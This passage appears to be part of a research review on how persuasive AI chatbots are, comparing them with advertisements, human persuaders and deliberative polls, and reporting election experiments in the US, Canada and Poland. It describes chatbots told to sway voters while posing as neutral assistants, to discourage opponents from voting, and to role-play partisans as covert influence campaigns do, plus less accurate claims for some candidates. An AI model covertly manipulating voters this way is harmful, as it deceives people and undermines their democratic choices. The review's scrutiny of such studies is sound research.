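However, the models may not explain the improvement, because the researchers changed the instructions at the same time. In 2025 each message was limited to 60 words, and the chatbot wrote five messages in a typical conversation, for a total of just under 300 words. The 2026 instructions had no such limit. One version asked only for persuasion and a concise reply, and the other asked for facts and evidence. Chatbots then wrote about 614 words in a typical conversation, more than twice as many, and the number of turns also rose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet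 could presumably have written 600 words too without the 60-word limit on each message.

Message length could plausibly account for the chatbot's whole lead over the advertisement. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) limited an AI to about 55 words a message and to human writing speed. Its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, which erased its entire lead over coached championship debaters. Taking 30% off the 20.3 points in the Yale survey leaves about 14, close to the advertisement's 13.5. But the AI also had to wait about a minute and a half before each reply, so the word limit alone may account for less of the drop. Researchers could separate the explanations by giving an older model the 2026 instructions, or a newer one the 60-word limit, and testing it against the same advertisement.

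The cause of the chatbots' lead matters more for forecasts than for judging what a campaign could do today. A campaign can let its chatbot write as much as it likes, but if longer messages produced the lead, there is no reason to expect the next model to extend it.

### Which model persuades most

The ranking of the models doesn't depend on the advertisement, and more evidence supports it. The table gives effects in percentage points, with standard errors. The November column combines four situations, because chatbots argued for or against each of the two policies, always opposing the participant's initial view. Comparing it with the August columns wouldn't measure progress, because in August the chatbots argued one side of each issue to everyone, including people who already agreed.

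| Developer | August: tuition | August: minimum wage | November: combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 22.4 (1.4) | 15.9 (1.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 18.7 (5.1) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 19.0 (1.3) | 11.7 (1.1) | GPT-5: 15.6 (2.9) |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 20.9 (1.3) | 14.1 (1.2) | Gemini 3: 14.7 (4.2) |
| xAI | Grok 4: 18.8 (1.3) | 12.7 (1.1) | Grok 4: 11.8 (3.0) |

Chen, Kalla and Le describe a stable order, with Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. At first sight, the November standard errors are too large to support any order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Grok 4 by 6.9 points, but their standard errors are 5.1 and 3.0, so the gap could be due to chance.

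Those errors are misleading for comparing models, though. They are large mainly because every model did much better in some situations than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, moved opponents of resident tuition 31.4 points towards it, but moved supporters only 7.1 points away. The researchers' averaging method treats such differences as uncertainty about a model's typical effect, which is right for predicting how the model would do on a new issue. But the same situations were easy or hard for all the models, so the differences largely cancel in a comparison.

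Claude's lead over Grok 4, averaged across the four situations, is about 7 points with a standard error of about 1.5, so the difference is real. Grok 4 also came last in all four situations. If the models were equally persuasive, the chance of the same model finishing last every time would be 1 in 64. Claude's average lead over GPT-5 is about 3 points with a similar standard error, so it could be luck. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 are indistinguishable.

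The August results only partly match this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 again came first on both issues, though its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is within the margin of error. Grok 4 was level with GPT-4.1 on tuition and slightly ahead of it on the minimum wage. So the data support ranking Claude above Grok for the November models, and perhaps Claude above the rest, but not a full ranking of all four.

The ranking also depends on the prompt. In November, GPT-5 came first of the four when told only to persuade, and last when told to rely on information. It is in the middle of the table because the table averages the two prompts, but it didn't rank there under either one.

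## AI tested against human persuaders

A campaign video can't respond to a voter's doubts, so a person who talks with the voter is a fairer comparison for a chatbot. Researchers often leave it out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven representative experiments on AI influence, four of which have no human baseline. In experiments that have one, the result depends on whether the AI is compared with a stranger recruited online, someone paid by results, an expert, or a group of citizens discussing an issue together.

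### How much the choice of human matters

In their 2026 experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues varied the human persuaders but kept the task the same. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were mostly models from 2025 and 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows effects in points on this 100-point scale.

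| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | From the top tenth of 1,154 workers in a four-round persuasion contest; prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week to prepare | 6.9 | 5.9 |
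| 56 elite debaters | At least semifinalists in a major international competition; chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's effect was nearly three times that of ordinary online workers but only about 40% larger than that of coached debaters, so recruiting the humans from an online panel can double the AI's apparent lead. The coaching itself may have done little. The last row compares the debaters with the AI in their own experiment. By the same measure, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching, but their own improvement was only about one point, which could be chance.

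Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI's 13.9.

Text chat suits the AI. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54, and a test that held it to human length and speed showed that its lead depended on this advantage. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and normally work in person, so their result in text chat is a poor guide to how persuasive they could be face to face. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, although exchanging stories seemed essential in deep canvassing.

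Most of the AI's lead also disappeared over time. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. This left the AI ahead by 1.5 points.

### Paid persuaders in a quiz

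Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, tested persuasion on questions with right answers instead of political opinions. They recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025. Each quiz taker answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader (another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet). For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The most accurate quiz takers and the most persuasive humans earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee.

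Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as a choice between the Incan and the "Shiamesh" civilisation. A third set required forecasts, such as whether New York would be warmer in two weeks' time. Persuaders knew the correct answers to all the questions except the forecasts, for which they saw recent trends.

Quiz takers chose the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human, a rate the paper calls compliance. Because that answer was drawn at random, someone who ignored the persuader would still comply about half the time. Compared with that baseline, humans raised compliance by about 10 percentage points and Claude by about 17.5, so Claude's effect was roughly three-quarters larger.

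Accuracy, the percentage of correct answers, shows the same pattern:

| Persuader argued for | Quiz takers alone | With a human | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 70.2 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| The wrong answer | 70.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 |

Claude was more helpful than the human persuaders when it argued for true answers and more harmful when it argued for false ones. An accuracy of 55.1% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

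A later version of the paper adds an experiment with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, which gave weaker results. That experiment had no human persuaders, so Schoenegger and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment, using only the two types of question that both experiments included. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek had a clear lead only when arguing for wrong answers, with 34.7% compliance against 28.2%. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments, so even that lead may partly reflect differences between the two groups of participants.

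Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about 1 point per question, which implies a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and had almost disappeared by the end. Human persuaders did as well on the last question as on the first.

Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust the AI. Compliance with Claude fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but hardly at all when it argued for right ones. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, their later compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. The same comparison among people with human persuaders showed almost no difference, which suggests that these quiz takers weren't simply harder to persuade from the start. Claude probably lost credibility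 when people caught it arguing for a wrong answer, an effect that an experiment with a single conversation can't detect.

A quiz answer is also easier to change than a political conviction. The quiz taker has no stake in whether a civilisation was called Shiamesh, earns money for being right and can't look anything up, so it makes sense to defer to a stranger who may know the answer. A voter's choice of party rests partly on values and loyalties that facts can't settle, and the voter has heard the arguments before and will hear the other side's again. The quiz is therefore better evidence about misleading people on obscure facts, such as where to vote, than about converting partisans.

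### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied debates on topics closer to politics. In 600 debates of about ten minutes, 900 people argued about questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

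The outcome was the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side after the debate, compared with ordinary debates between two humans:

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The paper also states that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure is the odds in the first row, 1.812 to 1, converted to a probability (1.812 ÷ 2.812). It leaves out ties, and it doesn't mean that 64% of people changed their minds. On the five-point scale, the advantage was 0.36 points.

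In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend. Arguing for a position can strengthen belief in it, so part of GPT-4's advantage may be that its opponents' belief in their assigned side strengthened less, not that it converted them to its own.

The original article concluded that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, with a p-value of 0.04 for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that p-value to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. The data raised the estimated odds by 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, so personal data may well help, but this experiment doesn't establish that it does.

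The corrected article still concludes that GPT-4 uses personal information more effectively than humans do. That conclusion requires evidence that GPT-4 gained more from the data than humans did, but neither gain is distinguishable from zero on its own. GPT-4 might have won those debates through general ability. On the topics people felt most strongly about, which most resemble electoral politics, Salvi and colleagues estimated a 64.2% advantage for GPT-4 with personal data, but the interval around that estimate was too wide to rule out no advantage.

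### Political consultants and partisan role-play

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 against eight American political consultants. The consultants wrote messages of under 200 words, and GPT-4 wrote messages of the same average length. The messages argued for and against statements about vaccine mandates, the deportation of unauthorised immigrants, and whether American elections are rigged. In late 2023, 4,955 Democrats and Republicans read the messages and rated their support for the statements on a 100-point scale.

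For some messages, the researchers told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of a partisan Democrat or Republican without naming a party. They expected readers to respond better to a writer who seemed to share their politics. Covert influence campaigns already use this technique. The role-play made little difference. A message written in the style of the reader's own party did about 1.2 points better than an ordinary GPT-4 message when arguing for a statement and 1.3 points worse when arguing against one, and neither difference was statistically significant. Readers identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the role-play may have been unconvincing.

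On average, GPT-4 without role-play beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. It led by 4.1 points when arguing that elections are rigged, 3.4 when arguing for deportations and 6.3 when arguing against vaccine mandates, but did not differ significantly from the consultants when arguing the opposite, left-leaning side of each issue.

All eight consultants were Democrats, and people may be worse at arguing for positions they reject. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their left-leaning ones, which is weak evidence that they tried equally hard on both. The left-leaning messages are the fairer test, and on those GPT-4 matched the consultants but did not beat them. Each position had only three human messages, and the consultants worked without the colleagues, time and testing that a campaign would give them.

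### An average of unlike comparisons

Against this background, one review's finding of no average difference is less surprising than it sounds. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. They expressed each comparison as Hedges' g, which allows results on different scales to be averaged:

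g = J × (average outcome with AI − average outcome with humans) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation is pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. A positive g means that AI persuaded more. The average g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, AI would lead by 0.6 points, with an interval from about −1.4 to 2.8. A g near zero means that AI did about as well as the human material, not that it failed to persuade.

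The interval applies only to the average across studies, so the effect in any one setting could fall outside it. About 76% of the variation between the 12 results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. For example, if AI led by 0.30 in conversations and trailed by 0.26 in written messages, the two results would also average 0.02.

These comparisons often test AI against human-made material rather than a live persuader. Nearly half of the participants, 8,411, come from the 2025 chatbot experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the human material was a campaign video. Two of the 12 results measure how effective a vaccination message seemed to readers, not whether it changed their views. Only three results, with 1,308 participants, come from live exchanges with a human: the quiz with Claude and the two versions of the GPT-4 debates. All three estimates favour the AI,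 although the one for GPT-4 without personal data could be due to chance.

The models are also old. Five results involve GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, four involve GPT-4, and three involve Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The search for studies ended on May 22, 2025, so the review includes none of the 2025–26 models that beat the debaters.

Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by AI model, format and subject. None of these factors had a significant effect on its own. A statistical model with all three explained 82% of the variation, but it estimates six quantities from only 12 results, and they warn that it may be fitting noise. For example, its estimates rank GPT-3 models as more persuasive than GPT-4 models, and GPT-4 models as more persuasive than Claude. Two of the three Claude results come from the comparison with campaign videos, so Claude may look less persuasive partly because the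 videos were strong.

The amount of text each side wrote fits the results of the individual studies better. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the human persuaders in the quiz, and the newer models wrote about five times as many per reply as the debaters. The AI led clearly in both cases. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, and the comparison with consultants used messages of similar length. In these two studies the AI roughly tied, except when it had personal data or argued positions that the consultants opposed. The studies differ in many other ways, so this pattern alone would be weak evidence, but the experiment that slowed and shortened the AI's replies supports it.

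Schoenegger and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Claude used more words expressing complete certainty, such as "totally". But Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans did and were still more persuasive.

### Citizens' discussions as a yardstick

Comparing an AI with a human persuader shows how far the AI can change people's views, but not whether the change is good or bad. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) judge AI influence by comparing it with the effects of deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

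The benchmark uses 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans rated proposals from one topic on a scale from 0 to 10, talked to one of six AI models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters talked about the topic, and the control group talked about travel. The researchers didn't instruct the models to persuade anyone. They asked participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, which is closer to how people ordinarily use one.

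For each proposal, the researchers then calculated the average change in support after AI conversations and the average change in the original deliberative poll. They tested whether the two averages rise and fall together across the proposals. A model does well if it moves people towards the proposals that gained support in the polls and away from those that lost it.

The two sets of changes were positively related for proposals on both American politics (p = 0.02) and AI chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such relationship in the control group, so the cause was talking about the topic, not using a chatbot or answering the same questions twice. The six models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, had similar effects, although participants enjoyed some much more than others.

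Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones. These figures aren't comparable with the persuasion effects in other studies, because they include movement in either direction, including random changes of answer.

In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but after the AI conversations it was essentially unchanged. The spread of opinions grew slightly after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. One possible reason for the difference is that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, whereas a discussion group contains people who disagree, but the experiment didn't test this.

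The benchmark is based on the assumption that people can agree on a fair way to change minds even when they disagree about which views people should end up with. This means nobody has to declare one policy correct, but someone still has to choose the experts and write the briefing material. Old polls also go out of date, so the researchers left out immigration. An AI that gave people better information than the organisers did could score badly if it moved opinion in the opposite direction.

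A model that influences people in bad ways can also score well on *DeliberationBench*. The score depends on the direction and relative size of the changes, so a model that moved everyone three times as far as a deliberative poll would score just as well. A model could also produce the same changes by deceiving people, which is one reason the benchmark is not meant as a target for training models. Its subject matter further limits its use for elections, since 36 of the 65 proposals concern how chatbots should behave and none concerns a candidate.

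## Chatbots in three national elections

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on the choice between candidates, where human campaigns have their smallest effects. They ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot measure. A chatbot raised the share of participants who said they would vote for the candidate it supported by about 2 percentage points in the United States and by 5 to 7 in Canada.

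### How the experiments worked

| Vote | People who finished | Chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2024 | 2,306 | For Harris or for Trump, discussing a policy or a personal quality |
| Massachusetts Question 4, 2024 | 501 | For or against legalising psychedelics, or about cats and dogs |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | For Carney or for Poilievre, with or without facts |
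| Polish president, 2025 | 2,118 | For Trzaskowski or for Nawrocki, under four sets of instructions |

The American experiment ran from 22 August to 5 September 2024, about two months before the election. Participants came from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in research. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), rated their likelihood of voting from 0 to 100, and said how they would vote if the election were that day. They then picked the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about why it mattered and how the candidates differed on it.

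The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o and could search the web, received the ratings and the written answers. Its instructions were to be subtle, positive, respectful and fact-based, and to pursue two goals. The first was to increase the participant's support for its candidate. The second was to make the candidate's existing supporters more likely to vote and opponents less likely to, for instance by arguing that a single vote makes no difference. After three rounds of messages, which took about eight minutes, participants answered the same questions again.

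Participants did not know that the chatbot was meant to persuade them, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that they did. According to the study's methods, the researchers introduced the AI as neutral and non-judgemental and revealed its instructions only in the debriefing. The results therefore apply best to a persuader that poses as a neutral assistant. Voters might be warier of a chatbot that carries a campaign's name.

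For Canada and Poland, the researchers dropped the personal qualities and the instruction to discourage opponents from voting. They also randomised the model, using GPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek in both countries and Meta's Llama in Canada. They found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the models.

### Preferences and stated votes in the United States

The group that talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump on the preference scale than the group that talked to the pro-Harris one. The gap was about 3.8 points when the conversation concerned a policy and 1.9 when it concerned a personal quality.

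Two reviewers doubted that such a shift matters, since a committed voter who moves from 100 to 98 still votes the same way. In the *Peer Review File*, which the journal *Nature* published with the article, the researchers answered with the question about how people would vote that day. It produced two pairs of figures, in percentage points:

| Candidate | Rise in stated vote after talking to that candidate's chatbot | Gap in stated vote between the two chatbot groups |
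|---|---|---|
| Harris | 2.13 | 3.06 |
| Trump | 1.41 | 2.22 |

The figures in the second column are larger because they combine the effects of two opposing chatbots. Harris gained 2.13 points among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot. The gap between the two groups is 3.06 points, so Harris must also have lost about 0.9 points among people who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot. Trump's figures work the same way, with a gain of 1.41 and a loss of about 0.8.

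If only one campaign uses a chatbot, the first column better describes what that campaign gains. That is a net gain of about 25 voters among the 1,174 people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot and 16 among the 1,132 who talked to the pro-Trump one. The candidate's lead grows by more than this because some of the new votes come from the rival. A pro-Harris chatbot would have widened Harris's lead over Trump by roughly 2.9 points among the people it talked to (2.13 gained by Harris plus 0.8 lost by Trump).

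There was no neutral group, though, so some of that gain may have happened anyway. The analysis of votes was also exploratory, whereas the researchers had committed in advance to analyzing the preference scale.

### Opponents changed preference, supporters became likelier to vote

The chatbots changed preferences mostly among people who opposed the candidate being promoted. Much of this pattern comes from the preference scale, because most supporters started at or very near the candidate's end and had little room to move closer.

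Likelihood of voting followed the opposite pattern. It rose by 2.6 points among Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot and by 2.4 points among Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris one. These increases came almost entirely from people who were not already certain to vote, as more than half of the participants had started at 100%. Among supporters who started below 100%, likelihood of voting ended up 4 to 5 points higher with their own side's chatbot than with the other side's.

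The chatbot failed to keep opponents at home. Both changes in their likelihood of voting were increases of less than half a point, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

Vargiu and Nai, who reviewed the article before writing their commentary on it, objected that the chatbot urged its candidate's supporters to vote but told opponents both that the candidate was better and that they should not bother voting. The researchers accepted that this makes the two groups hard to compare. They had expected the combination to move votes most effectively, but conceded that the mixed message may have weakened the effect.

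The effect on supporters is less certain outside the United States. Lin and colleagues found no significant increase in likelihood of voting among supporters of either Canadian candidate, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the American one. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to vote, while Nawrocki's did not. The Polish increase may be due to chance, because it nearly disappeared under the other three sets of instructions, which also asked the chatbot to encourage its candidate's supporters to vote.

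A stated vote can change because an opponent switches sides or because a supporter who would have stayed at home decides to vote. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is why the effect on votes in the United States was about as large among supporters as among opponents, even though scores on the preference scale changed mainly among opponents.

### Larger effects in Canada and Poland

In Canada and Poland, where the two sides' groups ended up about 10 points apart on the preference scale, the gaps in stated votes were also several times the American ones:

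| Contest | Candidate | Gap between the two chatbot groups (pp) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Carney | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Canada | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Poland, first round | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Poland, first round | Nawrocki | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |
| Poland, runoff | Trzaskowski | 11.4 | 6.5 to 16.2 |
| Poland, runoff | Nawrocki | 13.3 | 8.1 to 18.4 |

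The changes from before to after, 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre, are again the better figures for a one-sided campaign in Canada. In Poland, the gaps were larger for the runoff than for the first round, probably because a first-round voter whom the chatbot convinced that Nawrocki was better than Trzaskowski might still have preferred another candidate.

The shift of "10 percentage points or more" in Waldron's account seems to come from opponents in these two countries. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers report a change in votes of roughly 10 points among people who had not initially backed the chatbot's candidate. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the only change these people could make was to start backing the candidate. Without a neutral group for comparison, switches caused by carelessness or wavering count as gains.

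Lin and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the American effects were so much smaller: Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris; the American contest had only two main parties; and the chatbot gave opponents a mixed message. The American average also includes the less persuasive conversations about personal qualities, but this explains little of the difference, because the policy conversations alone produced a gap of only 3.8 points.

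The evidence best supports the first reason. American opinions of the candidates were unusually fixed. In the United States, people's answers before the conversation accounted for about 94% of the variation in their answers afterwards, compared with 79% in Canada and Poland. This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that information about a candidate persuades people more when they know less about that candidate. But no experiment has varied these factors within one country, so the mixed message may also have contributed.

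The Massachusetts experiment, which Lin and colleagues ran in the week before the same November election, shows that Americans are not generally hard to persuade. The effect on strong opponents of legalising psychedelics was 15 points, but that estimate is based on only 99 people, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable after talking to an anti-legalisation chatbot than to the neutral one, which argued that cats are better than dogs.

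During review, the researchers dropped their claim of a difference between opponents and supporters in Massachusetts. A reviewer had pointed out that the study ran dozens of tests without correcting for the chance that some would appear significant by luck. After the researchers added a correction, the main results held, but the Massachusetts difference was no longer statistically significant. The reviewer had also suggested that the correction would shrink the effects to the size of those found in earlier studies of human persuasion. That was a mistake, because the correction changes how confident one can be in an estimate, not its size.

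None of the samples matched its electorate. Supporters of the more left-wing candidate outnumbered supporters of the other candidate by 1,259 to 1,047 in the United States, 938 to 592 in Canada and 1,192 to 926 in Poland, where Nawrocki, the more right-wing candidate, won. In exploratory analyses, effects were also larger among people who trusted AI more. A reviewer was concerned that people who agree to chat with an AI for a study may be unusually open to it. The researchers agreed, and added that getting a candidate's opponents to talk to a chatbot would be a major challenge for a campaign.

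### A chatbot without facts

To find out why the chatbots worked, the researchers told some of them to avoid facts and evidence. The effect fell by more than half. The gap in preference between the two sides' groups dropped from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot had no detectable effect on people's preferences overall.

One reviewer called the instructions "extremely lobotomizing". They banned rationality, critical thinking and counterevidence as well as facts, and they required the chatbot to focus on a candidate's qualifications without giving any specifics. The researchers replied with samples to show that the chatbot still produced sensible text. In one, it compared Mark Carney to a ship's captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener, but mentioned nothing he had done.

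The samples show that the chatbot did not write gibberish, but the instructions removed more than facts. The chatbot also stopped rebutting likely objections and gave people less to think through, so the test compares a reasoned case with a string of metaphors. It is good evidence that voters respond to substance, but it cannot separate the effect of the facts from the effect of the arguments built on them.

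Removing other features of the chatbot made less difference. In Poland, one version ignored the participant's own views and concerns, and another received no advice on how to persuade. Neither did significantly worse than the standard version, but the estimate for the version that ignored participants' views is imprecise and is consistent with a loss of up to 6 of the 10 points.

### Accuracy by candidate

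The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but less so when they supported right-leaning candidates. Lin and colleagues used a web-connected AI model from the company Perplexity to rate each message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower than messages for Harris. The gap was 2 to 3 points in Canada under the standard instructions and about 6 in Poland. When twelve other models wrote opening messages for the American conversations, those for Trump again scored lower.

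A reviewer asked whether anyone can fact-check a claim about, for example, a candidate's competence. This is a problem with the scores. The rating model gave 0 to a paragraph praising Harris's transparency, on the grounds that it was subjective and heavily biased, and 20 to a defence of Trump's education policy, partly for leaving out criticisms. The ratings therefore penalise one-sidedness as well as falsehood, and persuasive messages are one-sided by design.

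The researchers checked the ratings in two ways. On 207 news articles, a related Perplexity model's scores correlated at 0.79 with the average of three professional fact-checkers, whose own scores correlated at only 0.62 with one another. A group of 801 Democrats and Republicans also agreed, on average, with the ratings of all 80 chatbot statements they saw. The second check is weaker because these people read the existing ratings before judging them, instead of rating the statements themselves. The checks make it unlikely that the whole American gap comes from a biased rater, but the exact size of the gap in points means little.

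False claims did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. Lin and colleagues found no association between accuracy and persuasion, but they did not randomly assign chatbots to lie, and the conversations differed in many other ways. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* therefore goes further than the data in calling AIs "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". Lin and colleagues called for an experiment that varies accuracy directly.

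### What remained after six weeks

Of the American participants, 1,936 answered a second survey before the election, on average 41 days after the conversation. Lin and colleagues estimated indirectly how much of the effect remained, by measuring how well each person's change of preference immediately after the conversation predicted their change at the second survey. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the whole change lasted and 0 that none of it did. The coefficients were 0.34 for candidate preference, 0.50 for voting for Harris and 0.63 for voting for Trump. The widely reported finding that about a third of the effect remained comes from the first of these.

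This method can find persistence where the chatbot had no effect. Suppose a person whose real position is 60 carelessly marks 55 before the conversation, then marks 60 both right afterwards and six weeks later. The chatbot changed nothing, but the data contain a 5-point change that lasted in full. The researchers adjusted for people's first answers, but this does not solve the problem because the adjustment cannot separate careless first answers from accurate ones. They also tested their method on simulated data, but the simulation assumed that first answers contain no such errors.

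Comparing the two randomly assigned groups again at the second survey avoids the problem. About 0.7 points of the effect on preference remained, or 26% of the original, which was not distinguishable from zero. For votes, the gap between the groups was 2.97 points for Harris, nearly as large as at the start, and 0.04 for Trump. A lasting effect should have appeared in both, so chance probably accounts for much of the difference. The researchers note that an effect this small is hard to detect with fewer than 2,000 people. The data are consistent with about a quarter to a third of the effect lasting, but also with none of it lasting.

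Nobody checked how the participants voted. When a reviewer asked for evidence of real behaviour, the researchers replied that they had debriefed people before election day to avoid influencing the result.

### The comparison with advertising

Vargiu and Nai write that the American effect of 2 to 3 points is larger than the average effect of political advertising. No participant in these experiments saw an advertisement, so the comparison depends on earlier studies with different people, elections and questions.

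It also compares the gap between two opposing chatbots with the effect of a single advertisement. If each chatbot produced half of the 2.9-point gap in preference, one chatbot moved preferences by about 1.4 points. The closest figure for advertisements is the 0.85 points that Hewitt and colleagues found for the 2020 presidential race, on a somewhat different scale. For votes, the chatbots produced gains of 1.41 and 2.13 points, compared with the 0.7 points that Coppock and colleagues found for advertisements. The chatbots probably had a larger effect, perhaps twice as large, but the difference in votes is within the margin of error.

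One reviewer asked the researchers to soften the phrase "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". The researchers had already added a passage conceding that the effects they found were "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the American presidential race.

American presidential advertising is the wrong benchmark for the Canadian and Polish effects, even though they compare far more favorably with it than the American effect does. The chatbots were much less persuasive in the American race than in the other two, and advertisements might have been too. Finding out would require an experiment that randomly assigns Canadian or Polish voters to a chatbot, an advertisement or neither.

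## Does a more capable model persuade more?

Larger models persuade people more, but the gain is small for the computing power it takes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from British experiments that training a model with ten times as much computation adds about 1.6 points to its effect on a 100-point scale of agreement. Changing a model's later training or instructions often adds more.

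### How the experiments measured scale

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 policy statements. Each participant rated a statement from 0 to 100 on three questions, explained their view in writing, talked to a randomly chosen model that argued for the statement, and rated it again. The control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect estimates adjust for participants' first ratings.

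The researchers measured a model's size by its effective compute, the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, when a model first learns from a huge body of text. Pre-training the largest model, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 64,000 times as many operations as pre-training the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B. Compute is a rough measure of capability because it leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves.

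Post-training also makes models hard to compare, since each company does it differently and in private. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore trained a set of open models, which anyone can retrain, on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary conversation. Among these models, differences in persuasiveness can't come from differences in post-training. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in compute added to their persuasiveness.

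| Models | Points per tenfold increase | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

Persuasion rises with the logarithm of compute, so going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as much as going from 10 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a flexible curve, which did not predict the results significantly better than a straight line on the logarithmic scale. With only 22 estimates, though, a flattening at high levels of compute would be hard to detect.

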